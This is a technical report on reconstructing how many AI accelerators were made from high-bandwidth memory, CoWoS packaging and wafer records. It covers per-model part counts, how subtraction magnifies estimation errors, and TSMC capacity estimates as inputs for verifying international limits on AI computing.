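# Counting AI accelerators from advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory records

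## What goes into an AI accelerator, and why would anyone reconstruct how many were made?

An AI accelerator is a chip designed to do the large amounts of arithmetic that neural networks require. Data centers use thousands of them to train and run AI models. The American company Nvidia leads the market with its graphics processing units (GPUs). Google designs its own Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), and Huawei, the largest Chinese designer, has a line called Ascend. Companies report revenue by business segment rather than by accelerator, so outsiders have to use production records to estimate how many accelerators exist.

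Engineers use the word "chip" both for a single piece of silicon and for a finished device that holds many pieces, and confusing the two can double a count. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, points out that Nvidia announced its Rubin server rack in 2025 as the NVL144, counting pieces of computing silicon, and renamed it the NVL72 in 2026, counting packages. In this report, "accelerator" always means the finished, packaged device.

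The package contains one or more logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supply the logic with data. Each HBM stack is a pile of memory dies that exchanges data over 1,024 parallel lines, sixteen times as many as an ordinary memory module. A circuit board cannot carry wiring that dense, so the logic and memory sit side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of very fine wiring. The interposer sits on a package substrate, a small multilayer board that connects the package to the server's circuit board.

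### From wafer to server

Production starts in a front-end fab, a factory that prints circuits on silicon wafers 300 mm across. Nvidia owns no fabs, and its annual report for fiscal 2026 names Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) and Samsung as the makers of its wafers. A front-end wafer record is any record of how many logic wafers a fab started, finished or sold. The fab's own records for each customer would be far better than the public evidence, which is indirect. TSMC reports each quarter how much of its wafer revenue came from each generation of its process, and Epoch AI estimates the number of wafers by dividing that revenue by an estimated price of $16,000 to $22,000 per wafer.

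A processed wafer may wait before it is packaged. *AI Capacity Constraints* (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023), written for the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, described Nvidia ordering H100 wafers well before anyone had the capacity to package them. TSMC kept the surplus in a die bank, a stock of logic dies waiting for packaging. It left these wafers a few steps short of completion and kept them on its own books, recording the sale only when it finished them.

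Testing and dicing come next, and Epoch AI estimates that they take one to four weeks. Testers find the dies that work, and a saw cuts the wafer apart. A step's yield is the share of units that work when they come out of it. Logic dies on advanced processes typically have yields of 50 to 85 percent, and larger dies have lower yields. The test log would show the exact number of good dies, but outsiders get an inventory figure in dollars, because Nvidia starts to count a GPU as work in process when it receives the die.

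Memory makers work in parallel. Nvidia buys from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and from Micron in the United States. These companies stack eight or twelve memory dies on a base die that acts as a controller, and connect the layers with vertical copper channels through the silicon. They presumably invoice by the stack or gigabyte, but they disclose only revenue, and do so unevenly. SK Hynix stated that HBM brought in 40 percent of its memory-chip revenue in the last quarter of 2024, while Micron has announced when its HBM revenue passed certain thresholds.

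TSMC then joins logic and memory using Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate, or CoWoS. Patel, Xie and Wong's *AI Expansion* (2023) explains that the process begins with a wafer that carries wiring but no transistors. TSMC etches holes into blank silicon, fills them with copper and builds layers of wiring on top. It places tested logic dies and HBM stacks on this interposer wafer, melts the solder in an oven, and uses resin to fill the gaps and encase the dies. It then grinds the wafer down to about a tenth of a millimeter to expose the copper from below, cuts it into units and solders each one to its substrate. Converting a record of CoWoS wafers into a number of accelerators requires the packages per wafer, which is the number of accelerator-sized interposers that fit on one wafer.

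Outsourced assembly and test companies (OSATs) such as ASE and Amkor offer similar packaging but have to buy the silicon interposer from a foundry. TSMC does not publish its CoWoS capacity, so public figures usually come from industry analysts, who give them in wafers per month. When a package fails, the logic die and the memory already attached to it are scrapped, but a supplier's sales ledger still includes them.

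The substrate is a purchased part. Nvidia states that it may buy memory and substrates directly, though its suppliers procure most materials, so the purchase order could be in the designer's files or the packager's.

Packaging, final assembly and final test together take about eight weeks. Once an accelerator passes final test, the designer moves it from work in process to finished goods in its accounts. Nvidia held $8.8 billion of inventory in each of those categories in January 2026. Contract manufacturers, including Hon Hai and Wistron, assemble and test the final products. The last step is to put the accelerators into servers. Nvidia sells the B300 in groups of eight or in racks of 72, while Huawei puts eight Ascend 910C accelerators in a server and links 48 servers into a system called CloudMatrix384. From here on, the records are familiar commercial ones such as invoices, shipping papers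 and revenue in a quarterly report.

The same accelerator appears in these records at different times. Epoch AI assumes that TSMC finishes the logic wafer ten weeks before the accelerator is sold and that packaging uses the HBM eight weeks before the sale. An accelerator sold in early April therefore belongs to the previous quarter's wafer and memory figures, and an analyst who matches records by calendar quarter will miscount whenever output is growing fast.

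### Parts per accelerator

To convert a record of parts into a number of accelerators, an analyst needs to know how many of each part one accelerator contains. The table counts only compute dies and working memory stacks, leaving out the small dies that handle input and output.

| Accelerator | Logic dies | HBM stacks | HBM (GB) | Interposers | Substrates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1 | 5 | 80 | 1 | 1 |
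| Nvidia H200 | 1 | 6 (inferred) | 141 | 1 | 1 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2 | 8 | 192 | 1 | 1 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2 | 8 | 288 | 1 | 1 |
| Google TPU7x (Ironwood) | 2 | 8 | 192 | 1 | 1 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 2 | 8 | 128 | 1 or 2 (unconfirmed) | 1 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 2 | 4 (inferred for the 144 GB version) | 144 or 96 | unconfirmed | 1 |

The H100 row uses the specification Nvidia (2022) published at launch, which lists one die of 814 square millimeters and five stacks of HBM3. The package has room for six stacks. According to Patel and colleagues, a piece of dummy silicon fills the sixth position for structural support, so someone counting from a photograph could easily count six stacks.

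Nvidia advertises 141 GB of memory for the H200, while Lockwood gives 144 GB in technical notes on the Hopper generation. The larger figure is exactly six stacks of 24 GB and matches the six places for stacks on the package, so the table lists six. Dividing a shipment measured in gigabytes by 141 when each accelerator physically holds 144 would overstate the number of accelerators by about 2 percent.

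Nvidia's article on the B300 lists eight memory stacks, each twelve layers high. A correction note at the end of the article says "12 HBM stacks instead of 8", but it evidently meant layers, because Nvidia gives the total width of the memory connection as 8,192 bits, which is eight stacks at 1,024 bits each. The chip's 288 GB capacity fits either count, since it could be eight stacks of 36 GB or twelve of 24 GB. The B200 has the same two dies and eight stacks, according to Epoch AI's description of the Blackwell generation, with 24 GB in each stack.

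Both Blackwell accelerators use a newer variant called CoWoS-L, whose interposer is a wiring layer with small silicon bridges set into it. In the table, the layer and its bridges count as one interposer. Converting a record of silicon bridges into a number of accelerators would need a different ratio.

Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* documentation confirms the two-die design and the 192 GB of memory. TechBriefly (2025), reporting on a Google conference talk, gave the number of memory stacks as eight, and The Next Platform's *With “Ironwood” TPU, Google Pushes The AI Accelerator To The Floor* also counted eight in a photograph. Google's total of 1.77 million GB for a full system matches 9,216 accelerators with 192 GB each.

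The evidence on Huawei's accelerator is spread across three papers. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes two computing dies that share eight memory stacks, and *SMC-AI* (2026), a paper on physics simulation, reports 64 GB of memory per die. Both call the part "Ascend 910". *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) gives the full name, 910C, for the two-die accelerator in the CloudMatrix384.

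The number of interposers in each 910C is less clear. The link between the two dies is compatible with either one shared interposer or one under each die. Until someone confirms which it is, converting a count of Huawei's interposers into a count of 910Cs risks an error of a factor of two.

The 950DT is newer still, with a planned launch in the last quarter of 2026. Epoch AI describes it as having two dies of about 400 square millimeters and, in the 96 GB version, four 24 GB memory stacks. If the 144 GB version also has four stacks, each holds 36 GB. The related 950PR probably contains no HBM.

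### Why the total matters

If governments agreed to limit AI computing, they would need a baseline figure for how much each of them already has. Each government would declare its own figure, and that declaration would be worth little unless somebody could test it against evidence the government did not produce.

Proposals for such agreements mostly start from sales records. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would have authorities collect several years of these records from chip designers, distributors and server makers, and compare them with the computing clusters that owners declare. It argues that even a classified government program will probably have bought its chips through traceable channels at some point. That seems right for a country that imports its accelerators, but it is much less convincing for one whose own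 companies design, make and buy them, because the government could pressure the seller as well as the buyer. Memory that such a country bought abroad would still appear in a foreign supplier's records.

A count of sales also leaves out accelerators that have been made but not sold. Reuters reported that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025. Earlier that year, new American export restrictions kept the company from selling its stock of H20s, a model for the Chinese market. Epoch AI estimates that stock at 600,000 to 700,000.

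Other proposals would track the hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that firms document every transfer and storage of components along the supply chain, and that inspectors visit fabs and audit inventories. With enough of these records and inspections, inspectors could draw up a material balance, which compares what entered a site with what left, was scrapped or remains in stock. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes tracing random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction, but acknowledges that chips already in existence would be a challenge.

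Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia alone sold 4.5 million accelerators in 2025. To count those made before any agreement, verifiers have to work backward from old records, much as analysts have reconstructed past plutonium output.

A limit would also need a defined unit, because accelerators differ greatly in computing power. Analysts usually convert them to H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, which amount to 880,000 H100-equivalents. The conversion requires knowing which models make up the total, so a count of packages is only a first step.

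### The claim, and what a record can deliver

The strongest version of the claim is that records from memory, packaging and substrate suppliers would give a more accurate count of accelerators, with less room for concealment, than records from every logic fab. Every leading data-center accelerator needs these parts, and each model uses a fixed number of each. Few companies supply them, and AI takes most of the HBM and CoWoS output. By contrast, AI accounts for only about a tenth of advanced logic wafers, and finished dies can be stored before packaging.

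Patel and colleagues made the core of this argument in 2023. All advanced accelerators used HBM, and almost everything with HBM went through TSMC's CoWoS packaging, so virtually all leading data-center GPUs passed through TSMC's packaging lines. They also named an exception, some Baidu accelerators that used Samsung instead. The claim is that packaging and memory records are a better source than the alternatives, which could be true even if the records are quite poor. It could also be true for Nvidia but not for Huawei.

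Whether a record is good enough depends on its use, and the least demanding use is to set an upper bound on the number of accelerators made. If *S* is the number of HBM stacks available, including stock from earlier years, and *s* is the number in each accelerator, then manufacturers can have made at most *S*/*s* accelerators. By the figures in the table, a million stacks are enough for at most 200,000 H100s or 125,000 B300s. (This calculation and the next are illustrative and do not come from a source.) An analyst who does not know the mix of models has to assume the one with the fewest stacks, which loosens the bound. If the record omits even one supplier, the bound is no longer guaranteed to hold.

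A best estimate takes more knowledge. The analyst multiplies the stacks by the share *a* that went into accelerators of that model, rather than into other products or a warehouse, and by the packaging yield *y*:

accelerators ≈ *S* × *a* × *y* / *s*

If *a* is 90 percent and *y* is 95 percent, a million stacks make about 107,000 B300s instead of 125,000. Most disagreement over such estimates will be about *a*, which depends on what the buyers did with the parts.

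The remaining use is to check a figure that somebody else has produced. This means working backwards from a number of accelerators to the parts they must have consumed, then comparing those parts with supply. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* lists this among the purposes of its data, which can be used to check whether the world made enough wafers, packaging and memory to support estimated accelerator sales. Agreement is reassuring, but it is not a second count, because the calculation starts from the sales estimates.

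A check is also better at catching declared totals that are too high than totals that are too low. If a declared total needs more HBM than the world produced, either the total is too high or the supply estimate is too low. A government hiding accelerators would instead declare too few, leaving a residual of HBM that nobody can assign to a known buyer. Epoch AI cautions that a residual in its own data can reflect buyers it does not track, idle capacity, stock held by suppliers or errors in its model. An inspector would have to rule out each of those before treating the unassigned HBM as evidence of hidden accelerators.

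## Why might packaging and memory records give a better count than wafer records?

Most public production figures give the total for a process or a market without breaking it down by product, so an outsider who wants to count accelerators has to subtract whatever other buyers took. The accuracy of that count depends mainly on how much has to be subtracted.

Epoch AI estimated that in 2025 four American accelerator designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) together used about 87 percent of TSMC's CoWoS capacity and about 90 percent of the world's HBM by value, but only about 10 percent of advanced logic wafers. Advanced logic wafers here are those made on 3 nm and 5 nm generation processes, which these companies use for their logic dies.

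A shorter summary by Epoch AI gives over 90 percent for both packaging and memory, and about 12 percent for logic. Timing probably explains part of the difference. The summary assumes that fabs make the logic dies 16 weeks before the accelerator ships, instead of ten. In a growing market, fabs process fewer wafers in the earlier period, so the same accelerators take a larger share of them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) gives about 11 percent for logic. These differences matter far less to the argument here than the gap between roughly a tenth for logic and roughly nine tenths for packaging and memory.

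The other 90 percent of logic wafers go into phones, PCs, networking equipment and other products. Epoch AI thinks Apple alone probably uses more 3 nm wafers than all four accelerator designers combined. Memory makers, by contrast, produce HBM almost exclusively for AI, and some of the HBM that the four didn't take went to other accelerator designers, so accelerators worldwide could account for more than 90 percent of it. Counting only Nvidia's accelerators would require subtracting more from each total, since Nvidia took 69 percent of HBM, 58.5 percent of CoWoS and 7.4 percent of advanced logic.

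Packaging records have an advantage over wafer records because of who buys the output, not because packaging has fewer suppliers. Advanced logic is about as concentrated among suppliers as packaging is, and more so than memory. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of the suppliers' percentage shares and reaches 10,000 for a monopoly. Advanced packaging scored 8,100 and HBM, with three suppliers, 4,174. Epoch AI puts TSMC's share of advanced logic at about 90 percent, and that share alone would contribute 8,100 to the index.

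### How subtraction enlarges an error

The arithmetic below does not come from a source. Suppose that factories produce a total *T* of some part and that accelerators take a share *a* of it, so other buyers take (1 − *a*)*T*. An analyst knows exactly what the others used but overestimates the total by a fraction *e*. Subtracting gives:

(1 + *e*)*T* − (1 − *a*)*T* = *aT* + *eT*

The correct answer was *aT*, so the accelerator count contains the whole error in the total, and its relative error is *e*/*a*. If the total is 5 percent too high, the count is 50 percent too high when accelerators use a tenth of the supply, but 5.6 percent too high when they use nine tenths.

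The analyst will also misjudge how much the other buyers use. If that estimate has a relative error of *d*, the count shifts by *d*(1 − *a*)/*a* in the opposite direction. A 10 percent error shifts the count by 90 percent when *a* is 0.10 and by 1.1 percent when *a* is 0.90. The table applies both formulas to Epoch AI's estimates.

| Supply | Accelerators' share | Effect of a 5% error in the total | Effect of a 10% error in other buyers' use |
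|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic wafers, 2025 | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Advanced logic wafers, 2025 (shorter summary) | 12% | 42% | 73% |
| HBM, 2024 | 66% | 7.6% | 5.2% |
| CoWoS, 2025 | 87% | 5.7% | 1.5% |
| HBM, 2025 | 90% | 5.6% | 1.1% |

When an analyst estimates accelerators' use by subtracting other buyers' use from the total, errors in the two figures can cancel or compound. Suppose accelerators used 10 of 100 logic wafers and other buyers used 90. If the analyst underestimates the total by 5% and overestimates other buyers' use by 10%, the result is 95 minus 99, or -4 wafers, which is impossible. If accelerators used 90 of 100 units of HBM, the same percentage errors give 95 minus 11, or 84 units, about 7% below the true figure.

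Estimates of wafer output can realistically be wrong by several percent. Epoch AI's estimates of TSMC's 3 nm output were higher than those of SemiAnalysis in every quarter of 2025, by between 4 and 13 percent, and by about 8 percent over the year. Epoch suspects the gap comes from its assumption of a fixed price of $20,000 per wafer, since real prices vary with the customer and the version of the process. If accelerators used 10 percent of all advanced-logic wafers and were counted by subtracting other uses from the total, an 8 percent error in the total would make the count wrong by about 80 percent. Press reports of capacity are no more exact. TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight* (2026) gives a range of 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month for the second quarter of 2026.

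*The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) calculates how many of Nvidia's new Rubin GPUs could be made if phone makers gave up some of the 437,000 3 nm wafers planned for them in 2026. Moving 5 percent of those wafers to accelerators would be enough for about 100,000 GPUs, and moving 25 percent would be enough for about 700,000. An outsider counting accelerators from wafer records who overestimated the phone makers' wafers by a quarter could therefore miss enough logic for about 700,000 accelerators.

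Packaging records give a better count because so little of the packaging total has to be subtracted to leave only accelerators, even though that total is also uncertain. Analysts' estimates of CoWoS capacity at the end of 2025 range from 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month, about 7 percent on either side of the midpoint, whereas estimates of total logic wafers can at least start from TSMC's reported revenue. But because accelerators make up 87 percent of the CoWoS total, that total could be wrong by more than 40 percent before it distorted the accelerator count as much as a 5 percent error in the wafer total would.

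Epoch AI derives its shares from estimated accelerator sales, so the shares indicate how much an error would grow but are not evidence that anyone has counted accelerators correctly from their parts.

### Stored dies and failed dies

Even a perfect count of the wafers bought for accelerators would not show how many accelerators existed at a given time. Logic dies can be stored in a die bank before packaging, as Nvidia's surplus H100 wafers were in 2023. Epoch AI has to allow for this in its own data, because Blackwell accelerators still in production at the end of a quarter may have used logic wafers but no CoWoS capacity or HBM.

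Outsiders can only guess how many dies are waiting, because Nvidia does not disclose how much of its work in process is bare logic. In its full model, Epoch AI assumes that about 70 percent of the unfinished units have entered packaging, with a range of 55 to 82 percent, based on how long each step takes. In its shorter summary, it assumes half. Huawei's output is harder to estimate because it has packaged accelerators from dies it stored much earlier, so its wafer records for one year may be a poor guide to its output in the next.

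Memory has a milder version of the same problem. Designers buy HBM before they need it, and Epoch AI assumes that it makes up 30 to 70 percent of the raw materials Nvidia holds for its GPUs. A sale of HBM stacks therefore shows only that someone could build accelerators with them. A record of completed packaging is better evidence because the dies and memory are already in one device, which needs only final assembly and testing.

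Yield is also a reason to prefer packaging records. Epoch AI gives front-end yields of 50 to 85 percent, so wafers with room for 100,000 dies could supply 50,000 to 85,000 working dies. This range covers dies of different sizes, so it would be narrower for one known design, but fabs rarely publish the yield of a particular customer's product.

A die that reaches packaging has passed its test, so the analyst no longer needs the front-end yield. The remaining loss is small. Epoch AI uses a yield of 95 to 99 percent for CoWoS-S, the older version of the process, which has a solid silicon interposer. Yields for Blackwell's CoWoS-L were lower at first. A change to the masks, the plates that carry the circuit pattern, fixed the problem by late 2024, though Epoch AI still assumes somewhat lower yields than for CoWoS-S. A percentage error in yield causes about the same percentage error in the count,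 whereas subtraction makes percentage errors larger, but the yield error still adds to the others.

### What full access to a fab would change

All of this assumes that the analyst has only totals. The fab itself processes wafers in batches called lots, and it has to know which product is in each lot because every design needs its own masks. An inspector with those lot records could add up only the accelerator lots. The inspector wouldn't have to subtract phone chips from a total, so a 5 percent error would stay a 5 percent error. The inspector could also get the actual number of good dies from test logs instead of assuming a yield.

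Full access to the fabs therefore removes most of the advantage of packaging records. However, a fab's production records still don't show which dies were later packaged and which remain in storage, in what is called a die bank. An inspector could account for the stored dies by counting them, or by comparing the number of good dies with the number that entered packaging.

TSMC already publishes a crude figure of this product-level kind. In the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), its chief executive said AI accelerators made up a "high-teens percent" of the year's $122 billion revenue. If that means 17 to 19 percent, accelerator revenue was $21 billion to $23 billion, or about 6 percent either way. Because TSMC knows its customers' products, even this vague figure is more precise than an outsider could get by estimating the revenue from everything else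 and subtracting it from the total.

The phrase also allows a rough check on Epoch AI's logic share, though this calculation, too, does not come from a source. Accelerator revenue includes packaging, and TSMC said that advanced packaging brought in slightly over 10 percent of revenue, or about $12.5 billion. Even if accelerators accounted for all of that, their wafers would have brought in another $8 billion to $11 billion. By Epoch AI's figures, TSMC earned about $63.5 billion from 3 nm and 5 nm wafers in 2025, which would make the accelerators' share 13 to 17 percent. TSMC's figure covers every designer and may include some wafers from older processes, so it does not contradict the 10 percent outright, but it suggests that 10 percent is on the low side. At 15 percent, a 5 percent error in the total becomes a 33 percent error in the count, still about six times as large as with HBM.

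An agreement between governments could require much more information than companies give on earnings calls. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes a regime that would track every new AI chip it covers from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation in a controlled facility, and would halt production at any fab where tracking is impossible. Inspectors with those records would not need to infer the number of new accelerators from industry totals. The records would help less with accelerators made before the regime began. For those, inspectors would depend on whatever lot records the fabs had kept and were willing to hand over.

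Packaging and memory records would also be of some use if a fab escaped inspection. *How to Catch a GPU* argues that a covert fab could not make frontier AI chips today because it would have to be too large and complex, but that a covert fab becomes feasible if the agreement covers less powerful chips. Dies from such a fab would not appear in any declared wafer record, but any HBM bought for them from a known supplier would still appear in that supplier's records.

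### Shares change from year to year

AI's share of logic wafers was low partly because packaging and memory were scarce in 2024 and 2025, which limited accelerator output while phone makers kept buying most of the wafers. By March 2026, Chiam and colleagues considered logic wafers the main bottleneck, because Nvidia, Google and Amazon were all moving new accelerators to 3 nm. They expected AI to account for just under 60 percent of 3 nm output in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027.

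Those percentages are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's 10 percent. They cover only 3 nm, while Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, which were set to outsell Rubin in 2026, are still made on a 5 nm-class process. They also include server processors and networking chips, which an analyst would have to subtract. Taken at face value, though, a 60 percent share would turn a 5 percent error in the wafer total into an 8.3 percent error in the accelerator count, and an 86 percent share would turn it into a 5.8 percent error. Wafer totals for 3 nm would then be nearly as useful as packaging totals.

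Other buyers' use of wafers is changing too. Liu (2026), in *Cloud AI squeezes 2nm capacity, pressuring mobile SoCs*, reports that makers of phone chips are moving their flagship products to 2 nm partly to avoid the crowded 3 nm lines. Phones brought in 29 percent of TSMC's revenue in 2025. 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*, a Chinese report on the company's earnings call, says that their share had fallen to 21 percent by the third quarter of 2026 and that TSMC was converting 5 nm equipment to 3 nm work. An analyst who assumed that phones still used as many wafers as last year would subtract too many from the total.

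The four designers' share of CoWoS capacity has also changed. Epoch AI estimates that they used 98 to 99 percent of it around the turn of 2025, and 83 to 86 percent for the rest of that year as TSMC added lines. Some of the remainder was probably idle, which makes counting harder because the public figures give the number of wafers TSMC could package, and that matches the number it did package only when the lines are full. This may be less of a problem for late 2026, because *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported in September that CoWoS was in short supply again, along with both logic processes.

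A reconstruction of past output depends on each product's share of wafers in the years when the accelerators were made. Even if accelerators filled every 3 nm line in 2027, the wafer totals for 2024 and 2025 would be no easier to use, because phones and PCs account for most of them.

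## How is CoWoS capacity turned into a number of accelerators?

For 2024 and 2025, then, packaging is the better total to start from. Converting packaging capacity into accelerators takes one multiplication:

accelerators = *W* × *m* × *u* × *p* × *y*

*W* is the number of wafers that the CoWoS lines can process in a month, *m* is the number of months, and *u* is utilization, the share of that capacity that TSMC used. The number of packages per wafer is *p*, and the packaging yield is *y*. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* does the same calculation in reverse, dividing an estimated number of accelerators by *p* × *y* to get the number of wafers used.

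Because *p* depends on the product, an analyst has to split the wafers among products before multiplying. The analyst also has to subtract wafers that carried server processors or network chips. Morgan Stanley expects processors to take more CoWoS capacity in 2027, according to *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* (Yang, 2026).

An outsider can work out *p* from the size of the package, and TSMC has given rough figures for *y*. The only sources for *W* and *u* are press reports and analysts' estimates.

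### Packages per wafer

A 300 mm wafer has an area of 70,686 square millimeters, but rectangular interposers can't fill a circle. A standard approximation for the number that fit is:

*N* ≈ π(*d*/2)²/*S* − π*d*/√(2*S*)

Here *d* is the diameter of the wafer and *S* is the area of one interposer. The first term divides the wafer's area by the interposer's. The second subtracts the interposers that the edge cuts through, counting one for every √(2*S*) of circumference, which is the length of a square interposer's diagonal.

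To estimate *S*, Epoch AI lays out the logic dies and memory stacks of each accelerator, allowing 11 by 11 mm per stack. An H100's die and six stack positions cover 1,540 mm², so its interposer can hardly be smaller than about 1,550 mm². Two dies of that size with eight stacks, roughly the arrangement in a Blackwell accelerator, cover about 2,600 mm².

TSMC states interposer sizes in reticles. One reticle is the largest area a lithography machine can print in a single exposure, 26 by 33 mm or 858 square millimeters. A 3.3-reticle interposer therefore measures 2,831 square millimeters. A 5.5-reticle interposer, the largest in mass production according to TrendForce's *TSMC Sees AI Wafer Demand Rising 11x From 2022–2026*, measures 4,719 square millimeters.

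The table compares the formula with a direct layout, which places square interposers in straight rows and columns and leaves a 3 mm margin at the wafer's edge. Neither set of results comes from a source. The last two columns assume that every package works.

| Interposer area (mm²) | Packages by formula | Packages by layout | Accelerators from 100,000 wafers, by formula | Accelerators from 100,000 wafers, by layout |
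|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,550 | 29 | 32 | 2.9 million | 3.2 million |
| 2,831 | 12 | 16 | 1.2 million | 1.6 million |
| 4,719 | 5 | 9 | 0.5 million | 0.9 million |
| 12,012 (14 reticles) | less than 0 | 2 | none | 0.2 million |

The formula works well enough for an H100-sized interposer, but its count is a quarter too low at 3.3 reticles and nearly half too low at 5.5. It allows for only a thin fringe of waste at the wafer's edge, but a 5.5-reticle interposer is almost a quarter as wide as the wafer. For the 14-reticle version that TSMC plans for 2028, the formula gives a negative number, although two squares of that size fit side by side on a wafer, and a third fits if the rows are staggered.

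So an analyst has to lay out large interposers directly, using their real dimensions. Few are exactly square, and TSMC may need wider margins than the table allows. In the opinion piece *台積電（TSMC）的護城河從製程精度轉為封裝面積*, 黃 (2026) estimates that only about 45 percent of a wafer is usable for today's large packages. At that share, a wafer would hold six or seven packages with 5.5-reticle interposers, fewer than the nine in the table.

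A mistake about which products the wafers carried matters less when counting computing silicon than when counting accelerators. In the direct layout, a wafer holds either 32 single-die packages or 16 two-die packages, so it has 32 dies in both cases. This error would therefore affect an agreement that limited total computing capacity less than one that limited the number of accelerators.

Wafers may not remain the unit of capacity. TSMC is developing a successor to CoWoS called CoPoS that uses rectangular panels, and TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026) gives mid-2027 as the target for pilot production. According to 黃, the first panels will measure 310 by 310 mm. Each would fit sixteen square 5.5-reticle packages, compared with nine on a wafer, so counting a panel as one wafer would undercount packages.

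### From year-end estimates to a year's wafers

Analysts usually estimate how many wafers a month TSMC can package at the end of a year. Epoch AI uses 13,000 to 16,000 for the end of 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 for 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 for 2025. It then draws a straight line from each year-end to the next and adds up the monthly capacities.

At the midpoints of the ranges, capacity rose from 37,500 wafers a month to 70,000 during 2025. The average was 53,750 a month, or 645,000 wafers for the year. The low ends of the ranges give 600,000 and the high ends 690,000. The same method gives about 312,000 wafers for 2024.

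TSMC doesn't add packaging capacity at a steady rate, though. If it had added all of 2025's new capacity on April 1, the year's total would have been 742,500 wafers, and if it had done so on October 1, the total would have been 547,500. Those are extreme cases, but there are signs that assuming a steady rate fits some quarters badly. Epoch AI runs its model many times with values drawn from its ranges, and in a meaningful share of the runs, the four American designers used more CoWoS capacity in the first quarter of 2025 than existed. Either the designers used less than the model assumes, or they used it at another time, or TSMC had more capacity by then than it would have had at a steady rate.

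A year-end rate is also easy to mistake for a year's output. 黃 gives 120,000 wafers a month for the end of 2026 and converts this to about 1.44 million a year. That is correct as an annual rate, but if monthly capacity rises steadily from 70,000 to 120,000 during 2026, the total for the year is only 1.14 million wafers.

### Is the capacity well documented?

TSMC does not publish its CoWoS capacity, though trade publications often report figures for it. The company's annual report states that its fabs could process more than 17 million 12-inch-equivalent wafers in 2025, but there is no comparable figure for packaging. When an analyst asked on the October 2025 earnings call how much CoWoS capacity TSMC would build in 2026, C.C. Wei, the chief executive, gave no figure and said, "The real number, we probably update you next year" (TSMC, 2025).

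TSMC's spending is also hard to use, because the relevant figure spans a wide range and covers much more than CoWoS. The *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) puts packaging, testing, mask making "and others" at 10 to 20 percent of a capital budget of $60 billion to $64 billion, which is $6 billion to $12.8 billion.

TSMC does release growth rates. TrendForce, citing Reuters, reported that in May 2026 TSMC forecast CoWoS capacity growth of more than 80 percent a year from 2022 to 2027. Focus Taiwan, the English service of Taiwan's news agency, applied the rate to CoWoS combined with SoIC, which stacks dies directly on top of one another. A few weeks earlier, TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Wafer ASP Reportedly Nears 7nm* (2026) had reported growth of about 80 percent over the whole period. Capacity would grow 19-fold in five years at 80 percent a year, but would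 less than double if it grew 80 percent in total. The annual rate is clearly the right one, but it doesn't give a number of wafers without a starting level.

The capacity levels come from supply-chain sources and analysts. Epoch AI took its range for the end of 2025 partly from *CoWoS Capacity Set to Skyrocket by 2026*, a forum post by Nenni that reproduces figures from the newsletter SEMI Vision. The post dates from late 2024 and marks the 2025 and 2026 figures as estimates, so one of the main inputs for counting 2025's accelerators began as a forecast.

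Other forecasts from around that time were higher. TechPowerUp relayed a forecast of 80,000 wafers a month in 2025, and Wccftech reported 90,000. SEMI Vision seems to have come closest. *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026), which 东方财富网 reposted from the Taiwanese trade publication DIGITIMES, puts 2025 at 70,000, the midpoint of SEMI Vision's range, although this figure too is based on what equipment makers told a reporter.

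Estimates for the end of 2026 have moved much further. Shilov (2024), in *TSMC to Expand CoWoS Capacity by 60% Yearly Through 2026*, described a plan that would have reached about 59,000 wafers a month, starting from the midpoint for the end of 2023. By December 2024, TrendForce's *TSMC Ramps up CoWoS Capacity across Taiwan* (2024) gave a figure of 90,000, and SEMI Vision gave a range of 90,000 to 110,000. DIGITIMES cut its estimate to 88,000 in June 2025 because it expected Nvidia's shipments to grow more slowly and thought a shortage unlikely.

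The shortage came anyway, and in December 2025 DIGITIMES reported that TSMC and its competitors had raised their plans for 2026. In March, Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, gave TSMC's target as 125,000. TrendForce's June report gave 120,000 to 140,000, and a DIGITIMES story reposted by 东方财富网 in July said the original plan of 110,000 had been raised to more than 130,000. Wccftech's early article had given 130,000 for 2026 when capacity was still 36,000, but its figure for 2025 was far off, which makes the 2026 figure less impressive.

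The most recent figure is also 130,000, from *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (AsiaAI.FYI, 2026), a newsletter's AI-assisted summary of a Taiwanese story from September. According to the summary, TSMC will reach 260,000 by 2028. The July story gave 200,000 as a minimum target for 2027 and 240,000 to 260,000 as the optimistic case for the end of that year. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) attributes the 200,000 to "market chatter".

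These revisions greatly change the count for 2026. If capacity rises steadily from 70,000 to 88,000 wafers a month, the year's total is 948,000 wafers, but if it rises to 140,000 a month, the total is 1.26 million. At 16 packages per wafer, the difference is enough for 5 million accelerators, more than Nvidia sold in 2025.

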